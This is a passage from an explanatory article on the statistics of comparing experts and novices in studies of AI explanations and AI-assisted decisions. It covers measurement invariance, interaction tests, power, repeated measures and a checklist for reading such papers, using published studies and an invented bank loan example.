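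| Perceived understanding: Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Chose the correct description: SHAP | about 32% | about 24% |
| Chose the correct description: Occlusion-1 | about 24% | about 39% |

Both groups rated their understanding above the midpoint of the scale, but only the students' score for Occlusion-1 was clearly better than guessing. The test may have been too hard, as Rago and colleagues acknowledge. For SHAP, they counted "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature" as a wrong answer, although many people would reasonably describe a SHAP value in a similar way. Medical students are a weak substitute for doctors, so the study can't show how experienced clinicians would respond.

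### Ten novices and ten experts

*Explaining AI Without Code* tested explanations in software that lets people train models without programming. Ten novices in machine learning were more satisfied with the explanations than ten experts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.082).

The researchers split the satisfaction scores at the median before running this test, so the result depends only on how many people in each group scored in the upper half. Seven novices and three experts in the upper half would give a p-value of 0.082, while eight and two would give 0.013, and six and four would give 0.37. A change of one person in each group could therefore have produced a clear difference or almost none.

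The paper also reports that novices trusted the system more, but it gives no significance test for this, and the trust questionnaire had an alpha of only 0.60. (The satisfaction scale had an acceptable 0.74.) The paper's claim that the explanations made the system seem more predictable is also unsupported, because every participant saw explanations, so there was no comparison group.

### Comparisons that test understanding or decisions

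Checkable outcomes can reveal that the "experts" are not better at the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific whether tutors' messages to students were examples of effective praise. Everyone first took a short course on the subject. They then judged 20 messages without AI, 20 with the AI's verdict, and 60 with the verdict and an explanation in one of three forms. The AI was right 80% of the time. The values of $d'$, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, follow from the published rates:

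| | Tutors correct | Non-tutors correct | Tutors' $d'$ | Non-tutors' $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | – | – |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% | 76.2% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 72.9% | 76.8% | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Chen and colleagues describe a paradox of expertise, in which experts score lower because they override good advice. The tutors rejected more of the AI's right verdicts, but they also rejected more of its wrong ones. Both groups were about equally bad at telling right verdicts from wrong, and the non-tutors scored higher because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. The tutors did no better than the non-tutors without AI, so it is doubtful that they were experts at this task. They were also much younger,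 with an average age of 22 compared with 39.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) found that experts understood the models they built with AI much better than novices did. The researchers gave 20 professionals half an hour to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They classed eight participants as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on self-rated skills and experience. They then tested participants' understanding with questions such as which facts the model used. The experts averaged 51% and the novices 22% (d = 0.86).

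Only 18 people got far enough to be scored, so the 95% confidence interval for this gap of 29 points runs from about −9 to 67. The novices' work was also more complete than the experts'. Two novice designers produced everything the task required but scored zero on understanding. The AI in this study did the work instead of explaining a decision, but the result is still a reason not to judge people's understanding by the work they hand in.

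Users who rate an AI more favourably can still be less influenced by its advice. In an investment task in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who knew more about investing gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust (d = 0.41), but those who knew less moved further towards its advice. A questionnaire alone could have suggested that the more knowledgeable group was easier to influence.

### When a rating means the same thing in both groups

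The experts in *Explaining AI Without Code* were especially critical of how detailed and complete the explanations were. They may have found the explanations less clear than the novices did, or they may have a higher standard for what is sufficient. To compare the groups' ratings, researchers need measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in both groups.

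Suppose the hypothetical bank asks its officers and borrowers to rate four statements about the SHAP chart from 1 to 7. The chart is equally clear to both groups, but the officers have a higher standard for detail:

| Statement | Borrowers | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The chart was easy to read | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| I could tell which facts counted against the applicant | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| I knew what the length of each bar meant | 5.0 | 5.0 |
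| The chart gave sufficient detail | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The bank would report that borrowers found the chart clearer by 0.4 points, or a third of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 1.2, but the whole difference comes from one statement.

Researchers can detect this with a factor analysis of both groups at once. It assumes that person $j$'s answer to statement $i$ is

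$$x_{ij} = \tau_i + \lambda_i \eta_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $\eta_j$ is how clear the chart really is to that person and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the number of points by which the answer rises when clarity rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the answer to expect at a fixed reference level of clarity. In the table, the intercept for sufficient detail is 5.0 for borrowers and 3.4 for officers.

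The first step is to check that the statements have the same structure in both groups (configural invariance). The check would fail if the borrowers' answers reflected a single impression of clarity, while the officers' answers reflected clarity and sufficiency as separate qualities. The two groups' scores would then measure different things.

Next, the researcher requires the loadings to be equal (metric invariance). Suppose the same gain in clarity raises borrowers' answers about detail by one point but officers' by only 0.3, because officers care more about which debts the chart shows. The gain would then look smaller among officers. If the loadings are equal, the bank can compare the groups on how strongly clarity is related to other things, such as trust.

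Finally, the researcher requires the intercepts to be equal as well (scalar invariance). The bank's questionnaire would fail this test, because officers give lower answers to the question about detail than borrowers who find the chart just as clear. A difference between the groups' average ratings reflects a difference in experience only if the intercepts are equal.

At each step, the researcher checks whether the added requirement makes the model fit the answers noticeably worse. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) allows the fit measure CFI to fall by at most 0.01 and the misfit measure RMSEA to rise by at most 0.015. Its questionnaire passed easily in the comparison between science and technology students and other students, where the CFI never changed by more than 0.002.

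*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) found that requiring equal loadings across groups did not make the model's fit significantly worse (p = 0.052), but requiring equal intercepts did (p = 0.008). The fit became acceptable when the researchers let one statement's intercept differ between groups (p = 0.094). *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* similarly found equal loadings across nationalities but had to let some intercepts differ. This solution, called partial invariance, lets researchers compare the averages that the model estimates. It does not correct the plain average of the answers, which still includes the faulty statement.

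Even a questionnaire that passes every step can give misleading results. If officers applied a higher standard to all four statements and marked each one down by the same amount, the bank would wrongly conclude that the chart was less clear to them. To detect this, it would need a measure outside the questionnaire, such as a test with checkable answers.

### When the groups are too small to test this

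A reliable test of invariance usually needs a few hundred people in each group, far more experts than most researchers can recruit. The bank has only 60 experts, and half of them see the chart. It can still publish each group's average for each statement and recalculate the overall difference, leaving out one statement at a time. In the example above, the difference disappears without the statement about detail, so the bank should be suspicious of that difference.

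It would also help to ask five or six people from each group to think aloud as they fill in the questionnaire, before the study begins and while there is still time to change the wording. An officer who asks "sufficient for what, a mortgage or a credit card?" is answering a different question from a borrower who has only glanced at the chart.

Comparing how much each group's ratings change is safer than comparing the ratings themselves. Suppose the bank adds a paragraph of text to the chart, and the average rating rises from 5.0 to 5.5 among borrowers and from 4.6 to 5.1 among officers. The officers' higher standard lowers their average by the same amount before and after the addition, so it doesn't affect the change. This works only if the loadings are equal across the two groups and the text doesn't alter anyone's standard for detail.

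### Significant for novices, not for experts

Many papers test an explanation separately in each group and conclude that it helps only the group with a significant result. This problem affects both the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues and the study of the cancer-risk tool. In the cancer-risk study, members of the public trusted the Occlusion-1 text significantly more than the SHAP chart (by 0.46 points, p = 0.009), but the difference was not significant among medical students (0.23 points, p = 0.345). For the Occlusion-1 chart, the difference from the SHAP chart was significant among the students (0.57 points, p = 0.035) but not among the public (0.39 points, p = 0.066). Rago and colleagues describe the two sets of results as somewhat contradictory.

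Readers can check this themselves when a paper gives confidence intervals. Dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, a measure of how uncertain an estimate is. For two separate groups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is

$$SE_{diff} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

For the text, the standard errors are about 0.18 for the public and 0.24 for the students, which gives 0.30 for the difference. The effects differ by 0.23 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.8. For the chart, they differ by 0.18 points, with an interval of about −0.5 to 0.9. Both intervals include zero, so the two groups may well have reacted in the same way.

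A study that sets out to compare groups should test the interaction, which is the difference between the explanation's effects in the two groups. In the invented loan study, the chart changed the borrowers' $d'$ from 0.33 to 0.25 and the officers' from 0.97 to 1.65. A regression can express all four averages at once:

$$d'_j = 0.33 + 0.64\,E_j - 0.08\,C_j + 0.76\,E_j C_j + \epsilon_j$$

Here $E_j$ is 1 for officers and 0 for borrowers, and $C_j$ is 1 for people who saw the chart and 0 for the rest. The interaction is 0.76, which is the officers' change of 0.68 minus the borrowers' change of −0.08.

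Suppose that $d'$ has a standard deviation of 0.9 among the 30 people in each condition. These are the results for the invented data, followed by a variation in which the borrowers improve too:

| | Estimate | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart's effect on officers | 0.68 | 0.22 to 1.14 | 0.005 |
| Chart's effect on borrowers | −0.08 | −0.54 to 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Interaction | 0.76 | 0.11 to 1.41 | 0.02 |
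| Variation: effect on borrowers | 0.35 | −0.11 to 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Variation: interaction | 0.33 | −0.32 to 0.98 | 0.32 |

In both versions, the chart has a significant effect on officers but not on borrowers. The bank has good evidence that the groups responded differently only in the original version. In the variation, it should say that it can't tell whether they did.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the AI's help affected tutors and non-tutors differently. It raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points among tutors and 4.1 among non-tutors, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.341). The researchers still emphasise that non-tutors gained more, partly because non-tutors scored significantly higher than tutors in two of the four conditions with AI but not in the condition without it. That comparison doesn't show that the AI helped non-tutors more, because the gap between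 the groups may not have differed significantly between conditions.

An interaction can also depend on the choice of measure. With the chart, both of the bank's groups made more correct decisions, but the borrowers' $d'$ fell slightly. The bank should therefore choose its primary measure before the study. It should also check for ceiling effects.

### What ten people per group can show

Researchers usually plan a study so that it has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference is as large as they expect. This chance is called power. For two equal groups and the usual threshold of 0.05, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

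$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

The formula is slightly optimistic for very small groups. More exact calculations give these limits:

| People in each group | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | d = 1.3 |
| 20 | d = 0.9 |
| 30 | d = 0.7 |
| 60 | d = 0.5 |
| 100 | d = 0.4 |

A difference of d = 1.3 is very large. It would mean that the average novice was more satisfied than about 90% of the experts. If the true difference were a more typical 0.5, a study with ten people in each group would have less than a 20% chance of detecting it.

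A significant result from such a small study is also likely to be exaggerated. With ten people per group, the observed difference must be at least d = 0.94 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction will be at least 1.88 times too large. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 clinicians per study and excluded 222 articles for having too few participants.

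Detecting an interaction takes even more people. With 30 in each of its four conditions, the bank has 80% power only if the chart's effects on officers and borrowers differ by about one standard deviation. If the true difference in $d'$ is 0.76, the bank's chance of a significant result is a little over 60%. Borrowers are easier to recruit than officers, but even an unlimited number of them would narrow the interval for the interaction by only about 30%, because the uncertainty about the officers would remain.

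### Many answers from the same person

Suppose the 30 officers and 30 borrowers who see the SHAP chart rate its clarity after each of the 24 applications. The bank now has 1,440 ratings, but they come from only 60 people, some of whom give high ratings to everything. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, the variance of each group's average is larger than it would be for independent ratings by a factor of

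$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 23 \times 0.5 = 12.5$$

where $m$ is the number of ratings per person. The 1,440 ratings contain about as much information on the difference between the groups as 115 independent ones. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval extends 0.44 points in each direction. A researcher who treated every rating as coming from a different person would report 0.12.

A mixed model takes this into account. For person $j$ and application $i$, it describes the rating as

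$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_j + u_j + w_i + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average difference between officers and borrowers. The term $u_j$ is person $j$'s tendency to give high or low ratings, and $w_i$ is how easy the chart for application $i$ is to read. The model estimates how much people and applications vary, and the uncertainty in $\beta_1$ is calculated from this variation. Rago and colleagues used such a model for their ratings, with terms for participants and patients.

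The term for applications matters because the bank wants to draw conclusions about future applications, not only the ones in its study. The study contains only six wrong recommendations. If the officers did better mainly because they all noticed one debt that the AI had counted twice, recruiting 100 more officers would make the result look more certain without showing that it holds for other errors. A fuller statistical model lets the gap between officers and borrowers vary from one application to another. It works best with many applications, so the bank should use as many as participants have the patience for.

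Mixed models can also handle decisions to accept or reject advice. In one version, called probit regression, the effect of correct advice on acceptance is $d'$, so the bank can estimate $d'$ for all four conditions from the individual decisions.

The numbers in brackets after an F often show when an analysis has ignored repeated answers from the same person. Chen and colleagues report F(1, 471) for a comparison of tutors and non-tutors, although only 95 people took part. Each person contributed five accuracy scores, and the test treated all 475 as independent. This can make a difference between the groups look more certain than it is. It can also hide differences in how people respond to the AI, because the test doesn't compare each person with themselves.

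### Averages and individuals

In the study by Ma and colleagues, the experts understood more than twice as much as the novices on average. Experts had the highest scores, and no novice scored above 60%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them, a data scientist with more than ten years in the job, had given the whole task to the AI and ran out of time before he could review the result. A company that let experts work unsupervised because of their average score would have misjudged these three.

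The two groups' ratings overlap even when their averages clearly differ. If borrowers give the chart an average clarity rating of 5.4 and officers 4.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group, a randomly chosen officer will find the chart clearer than a randomly chosen borrower 36% of the time. A bank that offered a simple chart to all borrowers and a detailed one to all officers would give many people the wrong version. Letting people choose, or testing them briefly, might work better than assigning charts by group. Researchers can show the overlap by plotting a dot for every participant.

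However, some of the variation between people is luck. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations raised average accuracy, but 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with them. Each had diagnosed only 16 images in each phase, so one or two lucky guesses could change a person's result. Even if the explanations had helped everyone equally, perhaps a quarter of the dermatologists would have scored lower the second time by chance, about as many as did. Luck explains less of the variation among the ten clinicians in the study by Nicolson and colleagues, who judged 65 images per stage.

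To find out who benefits, researchers need to observe each person many times both with and without the explanation. A mixed model can then estimate how much the effect varies between people after accounting for chance. The loan study can't provide this estimate because each participant saw the chart for either all 24 applications or none.

### A checklist for reading a published comparison

- What kind of expertise separates the groups, and where is the line? *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* split dermatologists at five years of experience, so people with six years and with fifty counted as the same. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers, and suggests that newly qualified ones may perform like final-year students.
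- Are the experts better at the task without AI? If not, the study may be comparing two groups of novices.
- Did both groups do the same task? Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 12 doctors and trainees diagnose skin conditions, while 104 lay people played Blackjack. Seven of the 12 changed the features that the AI had detected, compared with 23 of the 52 lay people who could do so. The difference could come from the task as easily as from expertise.
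- How else do the groups differ? Look for age, pay, place of recruitment and experience with AI.
- Did some people in each group see no explanation? Without them, the study can compare opinions of the explanation but not its effects.
- Could the groups have understood the questions differently? If the paper doesn't test measurement invariance, look for results for each statement, and be suspicious if the whole difference comes from words like "sufficient" or "complete".
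- Does the paper test the difference between the groups, or only report that one result was significant and the other was not?
- What are the percentages a share of? In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, non-experts corrected a mistake after right advice in 6.8% of decisions and experts in 1.5%. But both figures are shares of all decisions by both groups together, and the non-experts made far more of them.
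- How many people were in the smaller group, and did the analysis keep each person's answers together?
- Did the group with the higher ratings also understand more or decide better? If the paper measured only opinions, it can't say which group the explanation served better.
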